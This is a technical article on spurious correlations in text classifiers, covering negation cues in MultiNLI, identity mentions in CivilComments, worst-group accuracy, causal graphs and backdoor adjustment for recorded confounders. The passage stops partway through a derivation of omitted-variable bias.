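# Causal graphs, backdoor adjustment and disentangled representations as remedies for spurious correlation in text classifiers

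## Spurious correlation and distribution shift in text classification

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or not toxic for an online comment, or smoker or non-smoker for the author of a series of posts. Developers build one by fitting a model to texts that people have already labelled, so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The model can pick up anything in the text that helps it match the labels, including accidents of how the data was collected. If one hospital supplies most of the notes about a disease, the model treats that hospital's abbreviations as evidence for the disease.

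A spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but that the analyst does not want the classifier to use. Because the definition depends on what the analyst wants, a statistical test cannot determine whether a correlation is spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat this as a judgement to make for each problem, since a film's genre may be an acceptable clue to a review's sentiment in one application but not in another.

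Such a cue causes errors when the data change. Several remedies come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone intervened on a variable instead of just observing it. Simpler competing methods rebalance the training data without making assumptions about causes.

### What standard training optimises

Take n training examples, each a text xᵢ with its label yᵢ, and a model f with adjustable parameters θ. A loss function ℓ gives a small number when the model puts high probability on the right label and a large number when it does not. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

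θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In most experiments on this subject, f consists of an encoder and a final layer. The encoder, such as the 2018 language model BERT, turns a text into a vector of numbers, and the final layer turns that vector into label probabilities.

Every example carries the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of text that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the average, and a model can do badly on it with almost no effect on the total. The formula also doesn't distinguish cues that have a good reason behind them from accidental ones. This is harmless as long as new texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, suggest that text classification so often neglected outside influences on text and label because ignoring them reduces accuracy only a little if they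 stay constant.

### Negation words in MultiNLI

The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a classifier labels a pair of sentences by whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). To build MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

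Workers took shortcuts, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should make the task impossible. It classified about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, an older dataset built the same way, it reached 67%.

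Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the negation shortcut into a benchmark by marking each hypothesis that contains any of those four words. Their training set has 206,175 examples, for which Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list these counts:

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Share contradiction |
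|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 76.1% |
| Without | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 | 30.0% |

The crude rule "if there is a negation word, answer contradiction" ignores the premise, yet it is right on 11,158 of 14,671 negated sentences, or 76%. Its 3,513 mistakes amount to 1.7% of the training set, so a model that followed the rule on negated sentences and classified everything else correctly would still score above 98%. On text where negated sentences are divided evenly among the three labels, the rule's accuracy on those sentences drops to 33%, although the logic of entailment is the same.

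The counts show that the cue is available, but not whether a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this by having a language model rewrite sentences to remove a surface pattern while preserving the meaning relation, then measuring how far the classifier's probabilities moved. Of ten patterns that correlate with labels in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplies the odds of its label about tenfold in the data. A strong correlation in a dataset is therefore only a reason to check the model. The measured effect sizes are upper bounds because the edits cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed.

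### Identity mentions in CivilComments

The other dataset that recurs in this literature is Civil Comments, where classification errors can cause social harm. It comes from a commenting platform for online articles that closed in 2017 and made its comments public. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that the release held 1.8 million comments, most of them rated for toxicity by at least ten people each. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, uses about 450,000 comments for which annotators had also recorded mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

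In the training portion, 108,121 comments mention at least one of these identities, and 17,784 of them are toxic, or 16.4%. Of the 160,917 that mention none, 12,731 are toxic, or 7.9%. The rate of toxicity is about twice as high among comments that mention an identity. A classifier that learns this correlation will tend to flag harmless comments in which people say they are Muslim or gay.

An identity mention is a much weaker cue than negation in MultiNLI, since five in six comments with one are not toxic. The labels are also imbalanced, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would be right 88.7% of the time.

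### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides all of this, so researchers divide the data. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. MultiNLI has six groups, the six cells of counts in the table above. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(prediction = y | group g)

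For MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy however the proportions of the six groups change, as long as the texts inside each group stay alike. Accuracy on the new mixture is a weighted average of the six group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest.

Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT under standard training classified 82.5% of MultiNLI test examples correctly on average, but only 65.7% in the worst group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that this group tends to be neutral sentences with negation words, as expected if the model relies on the shortcut. More surprisingly, training accuracy was 99.9% even in the worst group, so the model had fitted the rare examples but still misclassified many new ones of the same kind.

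Idrissi and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a toy problem. They give a linear classifier one core feature that determines the label almost perfectly, one spurious feature that is only correlated with the label but is four times as large in scale, and 1,200 features of pure noise. Standard training learns the spurious feature fastest because of its larger scale, and that feature is enough to classify the majority groups. The classifier then fits the minority examples one at a time through coincidences in the noise, which don't help it classify new data.

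CivilComments needs more groups, so Koh and colleagues form sixteen, one for each combination of identity and label. These overlap because a comment can mention several identities. They split by label because a classifier could otherwise be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse aimed at the other. Their standard model, a compact version of BERT, reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group. The gap has not closed with time or better pretraining. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracies of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa under standard training.

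Reliance on identity words does not explain the whole gap, though. Toxic comments are scarce, and the standard model does worse on them in general. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, ignoring identity, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. They add that annotators may disagree more on comments about some identities than others, which would limit the accuracy any training method could reach on those comments.

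### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of text and label, P(X, Y). If this distribution can change in any way, there is no guarantee that a model trained on the old data will work on the new. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme example of a two-label task whose label probabilities swap, so that a good model for the old task is a bad one for the new. Useful theories therefore fix one part of the distribution and let another change.

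| Type of shift | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of texts | P(Y given X) |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common each label is | P(X given Y) |
| Confounding shift | P(Y given Z), how the label depends on Z | P(X given Y and Z) |

Z in the last row is a confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label. The author's gender can be one, and so can the document's source. Source is the confounder in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), which concerns clinical notes from several institutions, each with its own mix of labels.

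Landeiro and Culotta explain confounding shift with a classifier that predicts from tweets whether the author smokes. In the training data, 90% of women and 50% of men smoke. Among the users the classifier is later applied to, 10% of women and 50% of men do. Some invented figures show the effect on a single word. Half the users are women in both periods, and 80% of women but only 20% of men use the word, whether or not they smoke. In the training data, 82% of people who use the word smoke, compared with 58% of those who don't, so the classifier gives the word a positive weight. Among the later users, the figures are 18% and 42%. The word is now associated with not smoking, but the classifier still counts it as evidence of smoking, which pushes its predictions in the wrong direction.

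Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes this case. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the probability of the label given the features stays the same. Here the word is as common as before, but the probability of smoking given the word has fallen sharply. Under label shift, smokers would write as they did before, but the share of smokers who use the word falls from 59% in training to 30% later, because most smokers are now men.

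In that example the overall rate of smoking also falls, which might at least alert someone. It need not. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, describe a disease that affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the training data, then 10% and 50% in the new population. With equal numbers of young and old, the overall rate is 30% both times, and a method that corrects for changes in P(Y) finds nothing to correct. They also derive the right correction. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the new one, and assume that the remaining features depend on Y and Z as before. Then

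Q(y | x, z) ∝ P(y | x, z) · Q(y | z) / P(y | z)

where the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. For a woman whose tweets carry no further information, the old model's 90% becomes 10%. The formula calls for Z on every new example and for an estimate of Q(y | z). Text classifiers often have neither. In the setting that Landeiro and Culotta study, the analyst knows each author's gender during training and not afterwards.

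Such shifts can arise when a small training set contains a chance relationship between Z and Y, or when the relationship changes over time. For example, a topic associated with one political camp this year may later be associated with the other.

### Graphs, conditioning and do(x)

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the smoking example, gender is a confounder: word ← gender → smoking. The word and smoking are correlated in the data because gender affects both, even though no arrow joins them.

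The association disappears when gender is held fixed. Among women in the training data, 90% smoke, whether or not they use the word. The word and smoking are conditionally independent given gender, written W ⟂ Y | Z. An analyst can read such independences off a graph and check them against data.

Conditioning can also create an association. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, A → C ← B. A and B may be unrelated in general but become related among cases with a particular value of C. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts rating within the dataset even if it doesn't among all films. Inclusion in the dataset is the collider, and whoever collected the data conditioned on it, perhaps without noticing. This kind of association is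 called selection, and it arises because inclusion depends on both the label and the other variable.

The last piece of notation distinguishes observing x from setting it. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to occur. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets x from outside, which cuts every arrow into x and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In the training data, the probability of smoking given the word is 82%. Given do(word), it is 70%, the overall rate, and it is also 70% if someone deletes the word, because editing a person's tweets doesn't change whether they smoke. The classifier's prediction does change when the word is added or removed, and a causal treatment is meant to remove this mismatch.

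Robust training protects the worst-served groups by balancing, reweighting or retraining, and needs no causal graph. A causal method adds an assumption about how the data arose, and therefore about which relationships will persist when the data change. That assumption cannot come from the counts alone. For example, the MultiNLI table does not show whether the word "never" led someone to choose the label or the label led someone to write "never". Determining this requires knowing what the crowd workers were doing.

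## Drawing a causal graph for a text dataset

To use a causal method, an analyst first draws a graph based on what they know about how the texts and labels were produced, before training a classifier. The graph depends mostly on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text, what else influenced both, and how the examples got into the dataset. It determines which independence conditions the classifier should satisfy and which penalty to use in training, so a wrong arrow can make the classifier worse.

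### Did the text or the label come first?

Amazon shoppers can vote on whether a review helped them. The text is a cause of the votes, because rewriting the review would change the votes but adding votes would not change the review. Predicting the votes from the text is therefore causal prediction. The reviewer's star rating is a cause of the text, because the reviewer wrote the text to explain why they liked or disliked the product. Predicting the rating from the text is anti-causal prediction, since it goes from an effect to its cause. Veitch and colleagues use both cases as their running examples. The same collection of reviews can supply both kinds of problem, depending on which label the classifier predicts.

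The distinction comes from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a first-hand account, the idea arose when the researchers, who had expected classifiers to predict effects from causes, noticed that classifiers more often predicted causes from effects.

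They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. For example, readers' standards for a helpful review should not shift just because more people start reviewing shoes. If this holds, a new mix of texts in causal prediction is covariate shift, and the old P(Y given X) still applies. In anti-causal prediction, a new mix of labels is label shift, and the analyst can recompute the prediction with Bayes' rule, P(Y given X) = P(X given Y) · P(Y) / P(X).

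Unlabelled texts carry information only about P(X). In the causal direction, P(X) carries no information about P(Y given X), so adding unlabelled texts to the training data shouldn't help, but it may help in the anti-causal direction.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) applies this to language data. Its rule of thumb is that whichever came first, the text or the label, is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other in response to it. Tagging and information extraction are causal, because annotators work from a finished text. Predicting review sentiment or author attributes is anti-causal, as in the example of the smokers and their tweets. For some tasks, the direction depends on the dataset. For SQuAD, annotators read a Wikipedia passage and wrote questions to fit answers in it. Natural Questions started from search queries, and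 annotators looked for the answers. Question answering is therefore anti-causal in SQuAD and causal in Natural Questions, and developers often pool such datasets without noticing the difference.

CivilComments is causal, meaning the text causes the label, because raters judged comments that already existed. MNLI is anti-causal, because crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to match it. Clinical notes can be either. A diagnosis causes the text if the doctor made it before writing the note, but the text causes a billing code if a clerk assigned the code by reading the note.

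To test whether causal direction matters in practice, Jin and colleagues collected published results. Unlabelled data improved performance by 0.04 points on average in 55 causal cases and by 1.70 points in 50 anti-causal ones. Adapting a model to a new domain with a small labelled sample improved performance by 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and by 1.26 in 11 anti-causal ones. Both differences agree with the theory and are statistically significant (p = 0.011 and 0.023). However, the spread within each set is at least as large as the average, and the two sets contain different tasks, some of which have received far more research than others. The comparison supports using direction as a rough guide to what will work, but gives much less support for treating it as a law.

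Even in standard examples such as review ratings, the causal direction can be disputed. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, argue that some reviewers choose a star rating first and then justify it, while others work out a rating by writing the review. To tell these cases apart, they use a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end. They score the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5, then compute the average over all sentences and the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. If the actual rating is closer to the overall average, they treat the text as the cause of the rating. Otherwise, they treat the rating as the cause of the text. For example, one four-star review of a casino bar has four warm sentences and ends with a lukewarm tip about dipping sauce. Its overall average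 is 3.9 and its peak-and-end average is 3.1, so they treat the text as the cause.

By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. But nobody checked these results with the reviewers, and the test has to put every review in one class or the other, so a measure unrelated to causal direction could also produce a fairly even split. The result is a reason to doubt that one arrow fits every review, but it doesn't establish how many reviews go each way.

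*How opinions are received by online communities* (2009) describes an experiment in which independent annotators judged Amazon reviews against a precise definition of helpfulness, based on thoroughness. Their judgements differed significantly from the helpfulness votes on the site. A causal graph can still have an arrow from text to vote, but something besides thoroughness must also affect the votes, and the graph needs to include it.

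### Splitting the text by its relation to Y and Z

The next variable to place is Z, which the analyst doesn't want to influence predictions. In the helpfulness case, Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues picture a classifier that changes its estimate of a review's helpfulness when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". In the star-rating case, Z is the film's genre, and the prediction changes when someone replaces Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romantic lead.

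A text has too many properties, such as topic, tone, length and level of detail, to draw an arrow for each. Veitch and colleagues instead sort everything in the text into three parts according to its causal links with Y and Z, without specifying what each part contains. In the table, the length and Sandler examples are theirs and the others are invented.

| Part of the text | Predicting helpfulness, Z = sentiment | Predicting stars, Z = genre |
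|---|---|---|
| X_Z^⊥: Z does not affect it | Sizing information that the reviewer would give in any mood | Praise or complaint that would suit any film |
| X_Y^⊥: affected by Z, no causal link to Y | Cheerful words that don't sway voters | "Spaceship" in a review of science fiction |
| X_Y∧Z: linked to both | Length, if enthusiastic reviewers write more and readers value the detail | "Sandler", if he appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres |

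A classifier whose predictions would stay the same had Z been different can use only the first row. That property is counterfactual invariance.

The two graphs differ most in the third row. In the helpfulness case, it forms a chain, sentiment → length → votes, so sentiment affects the votes through the text. In the star-rating case, both arrows point into the text, rating → "Sandler" ← genre, which makes this part of the text a collider. Even if genre and rating are unrelated across all films, they are related among reviews that mention Sandler, because a comedy with him is probably good and a drama with him is probably bad. A classifier always works from a given text, so it conditions on the collider, and genre helps it predict the rating even if the data contain no bias.

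In one special case there is little room for argument about whether an association is spurious. Veitch and colleagues define the association between Y and Z as purely spurious if

Y ⟂ X | X_Z^⊥, Z

This means that someone who knows Z and has the part of the text that Z doesn't affect would learn nothing more about the label from the rest. To build a case that should meet the definition, they took Amazon reviews, assigned each a random binary Z, and changed common words according to its value, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They then selected reviews so that Z and the star rating were correlated. The altered words predict the rating in that dataset but carry almost no information about the product.

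Length in the helpfulness case does not meet the definition, because a longer review really is more useful to readers. One drawback of the approach is therefore that a classifier that ignores everything sentiment affects would discard information that holds in every future dataset. Another is that Veitch and colleagues, as they acknowledge, simplify their graphs by treating X_Z^⊥ as statistically independent of Z, when the two may share a cause. If shoe buyers are both happier and more inclined to mention sizing, a method that enforces independence from sentiment will also suppress the sizing information.

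### Confounding and selection

The graph so far leaves out the associations between Y and Z that don't run through the text. These have two main sources.

The first is confounding by a third variable U that influences both. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Positive sentiment and helpful votes would then be correlated through product type (Z ← U → Y), even if no voter cares about tone. With star ratings, the reviewer's taste can be the confounder. Fans of romantic comedies may rate every film more generously than horror fans do, and their taste also affects which genre they review.

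The second source is selection, as in the dataset limited to films with many reviews. Selection is easy to mistake for confounding. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) lists a search engine that returns positive reviews for famous films as an example of confounding. But this is selection, because the search engine affects which reviews end up in the dataset, not whether a film is famous or a review is positive. If the dataset contained every text of its kind, an association due to confounding would remain, while one due to selection would disappear.

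Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, add a third mechanism, in which the label itself produces the unwanted feature, Y → Z → text. They planted all three in real corpora, and their recipes show how the processes differ:

- For a label-generated feature, they inserted a marker word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training set and 90% in another.
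- For confounding, they tossed a coin for each example, let it influence the label, and inserted a marker that copied the coin with an error rate of 1% or 10%.
- For selection, they changed no text and discarded examples until 70% or 90% of the rest had a feature that matched the label.

The negation words in MNLI fit the first of these best, because the assigned label prompted the negation.

Grunenwald and colleagues also had to use judgement in choosing the causal directions for their tasks. They treat the topic of a news article as an effect of its text, because the content determines the category, but they treat the genre of a film as a cause of its plot description. One could as easily argue that an editor commissions a piece for the sports pages and the journalist then writes it, which would make the topic a cause of the text. Choosing between these directions requires knowing who assigned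 the category and when.

### The dispute over which features are spurious

Most researchers who write about spurious correlations never draw such a graph. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) define the term causally. More often, papers call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or is not something a person would use (18%), and some give more than one reason. For text, researchers disagree most about whether correlations between single words and labels are spurious.

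Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that tests language understanding. With two labels, P(y | word) should therefore be 0.5 for every word. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because it can appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate sentiment labels should use the word, but their claim is about what it takes to show that a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

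They also explain why real datasets never meet this standard. Suppose that a person composing examples discards a fraction r of those in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. The share of the word's occurrences that have the favoured label rises from one half to

P(y given word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. The usual test statistic for a difference from 50% is then about 0.5 when the word occurs 100 times, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 5.3 when it occurs 10,000 times. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn, but doesn't reduce it. The paper's test flags many words in SNLI, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". A model trained on SNLI also favoured the labels associated with the flagged words. Given a single word as input, it assigned the associated label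 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for strongly flagged words than for weakly flagged ones. One-word inputs are very unlike real sentence pairs, so this result doesn't show how many errors the bias causes.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show that balancing data until no single word predicts a label can leave spurious correlations in place, while balancing it further can remove what a model needs to learn. Take four training texts, "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still learn that "very good" is always positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem arises with triples, and once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced,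 the model has nothing left to learn. They add that people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is usually pleased, and that a model without such defaults would understand language worse.

Balancing can also be unnecessary. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran their editing test on sentiment classifiers, they found no correlated surface pattern that the models relied on, and training against the correlated patterns anyway did not help.

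*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy language to separate correlation from causal influence. Each sentence names a food, adds "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. The food has no effect on the sentiment, but reviewers in this dataset happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the link. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label.

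A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose the positive sentences in a dataset are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". No verb or adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either the verb or the adjective in a sentence flips its label.

Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is most worrying when changing the word wouldn't change the label. In another city α might well be negative, whereas "delicious" is unlikely to become negative. How often people say things varies much more from place to place than what the words mean. This criterion works for "pizza" but not for negation. In the toy language, changing "isn't" affects sentiment just as changing the adjective does, so neither correlation nor causal influence gives a reason to single out negation as the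 shortcut.

Joshi and colleagues supply the missing distinction with two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature x and a label y, averaged over the contexts in which they occur:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with feature x and label y would lose that label if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain label y if someone added the feature.

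Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. Some spurious features are also unnecessary, while others are necessary. The name Spielberg in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for positive sentiment, and a classifier should ignore it. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for a contradiction with the premise that the differential grows, because removing it removes the contradiction. It is not sufficient, because many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing, so a classifier has to use the word together with the rest of the sentence rather than alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the spurious features studied in language understanding, including negation and word overlap between premise and hypothesis, are of this second kind.

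To test whether the difference matters, they balanced the labels within groups of MNLI examples, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. When the groups differed only in whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", an irrelevant feature they had added, accuracy was about the same on both. When the groups differed in word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different skills. Low-overlap pairs can require world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold, while high-overlap pairs can require only recognising a synonym, as in "the whole week" and "the entire week".

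The two kinds of feature also call for different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that flips the true label and check that the prediction changes with it. Swapping directors' names works as an invariance test, but deleting "not" doesn't, because the prediction should change. Tests of necessary features are also harder to interpret. On pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time on examples from MNLI and 56.2% on HANS, a dataset written to expose models' reliance on word overlap. HANS also contains passives and other constructions that are rare in MNLI, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

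The scheme is hard to apply because someone has to judge what the label would be after each edit, which takes a lot of work. Almost any phrase also fails to be sufficient in some context, so the definition, taken literally, makes every feature spurious to some degree.

For MNLI, Veitch and colleagues draw the arrow from label to text, while Joshi and colleagues draw it from words to label. The first graph describes the recorded label, which was set before the sentence was written, so deleting "not" from the finished file leaves it unchanged. The second describes the label a careful reader would give the sentence, which does depend on "not". The first graph suits questions about how the dataset acquired its biases, and the second those about how a competent classifier should treat a given word.

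### What the data can and cannot test

Even with the label fixed, different graphs can produce identical data. Here is an invented set of 100 reviews:

| | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 16 |
| Negative | 16 | 34 |

Three different accounts would produce exactly these counts. Happy reviewers may write in more detail and readers may reward it, so that sentiment affects votes through the text. Or half the reviews may be of books, where 80% are positive and 80% helpful, and half of clothes, where both figures are 20%, with no link between sentiment and votes within either group. Or all four combinations may have been equally common, with 34 reviews each, before the collector lost 18 positive unhelpful reviews and 18 negative helpful ones. But on a site that sells only clothes, the association would persist under the first account and vanish under the second.

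Recording another variable can help. If the dataset included product type, the analyst could check whether sentiment and votes are unrelated among books, as they should be under the second account. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine what such checks can establish when the data come from several sources, such as hospitals. If all the relevant attributes are recorded and all relate to the label in the same way, independence tests can show whether the label caused the attributes, a confounder influenced both, or selection linked them. If the sources also differ in the true causes of the label, for example because more women visit one of the hospitals, the tests can no longer distinguish these cases and a person has to specify which one applies. Kaur and colleagues point out that the analyst needs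 to know only the type of relationship, not the whole graph.

The causal direction between text and label is even harder to test. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that no independence test can distinguish X → Y from Y → X when there are only two variables, because there is no third to condition on. Extra assumptions can make the direction identifiable. For instance, if the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of this form generally fits in only one direction. Jin and colleagues tried a related idea on translations, where they knew which text was the original. They reasoned that describing the cause first and then the effect should take fewer bits than the reverse. This held in five of six datasets, with the exception of French texts translated into English. The result is encouraging evidence that causal direction leaves a trace in language, but an analyst with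 a single dataset would not know whether it was an exception.

Counterfactual invariance can't be observed directly, because nobody sees the review the same person would have written in a different mood. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) notes that conditional independence is one of the only testable implications of this invariance. A classifier that fails the independence test for the correct graph is not invariant, but one that passes may still change its prediction for individual texts.

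People easily lose track of how a dataset was made, so Jin and colleagues recommend that dataset builders record the causal direction when they collect the data. They can either collect data in only one direction and say so, or mark which half of each pair came first.

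## Backdoor adjustment with a recorded confounder

When a confounder influences both texts and labels, and the training data record its value for every example, the analyst can adjust for it. Epidemiologists do this routinely. For example, age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy they are, so a study of exercise compares people of the same age and then averages over the ages. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta applied this adjustment to text. As far as they knew, nobody had used it before to make text classifiers more robust. They extended the method and tested it on more data in 2018.

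This method was intended for social media research, where a researcher knows the gender or age of the users in the training data but not of the new users to classify.

### The formula and the weights it changes

Training has two steps. The first is to fit a classifier that takes Z as an input alongside the text, which gives P(y | x, z). The second is to count how common each value of Z is, which gives P(z). For a new text x, the classifier makes one prediction for each possible value of Z, and the method averages them:

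P_adj(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

If Z is gender, this means predicting once as if a woman had written the posts and once as if a man had, then averaging the two predictions, weighted by the shares of women and men in the training data regardless of what the posts say.

In an ordinary classifier, the posts do affect them. By the law of total probability, its output is the same sum with different weights:

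P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

Here P(z | x) is the probability that the author is a woman given these posts. A standard classifier never computes it, but if the classifier fits the training data well, its predictions match those of a procedure that first guesses the author's gender from the posts and then uses the guess to predict the label. Backdoor adjustment replaces P(z | x) with P(z), so the text no longer serves as evidence about Z. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) use p(y | x) for the adjusted quantity as well, which can confuse readers because it usually differs from the ordinary conditional probability when text and confounder are related.

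When Z has two values, subtracting one formula from the other shows what the adjustment takes away:

P(y | x) − P_adj(y | x) = [P(y | x, z=1) − P(y | x, z=0)] · [P(z=1 | x) − P(z=1)]

The first factor is how much the confounder matters for the label once the text is known. The second is how much the text reveals about the confounder. If either is zero, the two classifiers agree.

In the smoking example, half the users are women, and 90% of women and 50% of men smoke. Women make up 80% of the people who use the word and 20% of those who don't.

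| | Plain classifier | Adjusted classifier | True rate if women's smoking falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Without the word | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 |

After the shift, the plain classifier ranks the users in the wrong order, while the adjusted one gives them the same score, 0.70. That score is far above the new overall rate of 30% because the adjusted classifier still uses the old figure of 90% for women, which the formula does not update. With a cut-off of 0.5, both classifiers would label everyone a smoker and be right 30% of the time.

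The adjustment does better when the overall rate stays the same. If women's smoking fell to 50% while men's rose to 90%, the true rates would be 58% with the word and 82% without it. The adjusted prediction of 0.70 would then be correct on average, and the plain predictions would be exactly reversed. Landeiro and Culotta's controlled experiments fit this case, since they keep P(Y) and P(Z) the same in training and testing.

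Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, use the same decomposition to explain why classifiers fail on notes from several hospitals. For the parts of a text that have no link to the label except through Z, the prediction is

P(y | text) = Σ_z P(y | z) · P(z | text)

The second factor, which they call inference, can carry over to new data. A hospital's abbreviations still identify the hospital, just as the word in the table still indicates women. The error comes from the first factor, because the label has become more or less common at that hospital since training.

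Words that do bear on the label still affect the prediction after adjustment. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers mention a lighter, among both women and men. For someone who mentions one, P(y | x, z) is 0.96 for a woman and 0.75 for a man, so the adjusted prediction is 0.86. For someone who doesn't, P(y | x, z) is 0.82 for a woman and 0.33 for a man, so the adjusted prediction is 0.58. Mentioning a lighter therefore raises the adjusted prediction by 28 percentage points, while the gendered word has no effect on it.

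The adjusted classifier also gives women a slightly higher average prediction than men (0.73 against 0.69), because more women in the training data smoke and so more of them mention lighters. Landeiro and Culotta do not aim to remove such differences, and contrast their aim with fairness research that tries to spread predictions evenly across groups. They point out that health status varies between demographic groups.

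### Omitted-variable bias

Social scientists know this problem from regression, where they call it omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the label depends on a text feature x and a confounder z,

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

and that z is itself related to x,

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

where ε and τ are random errors. If a researcher leaves z out of the regression, the second equation in effect replaces z in the first:

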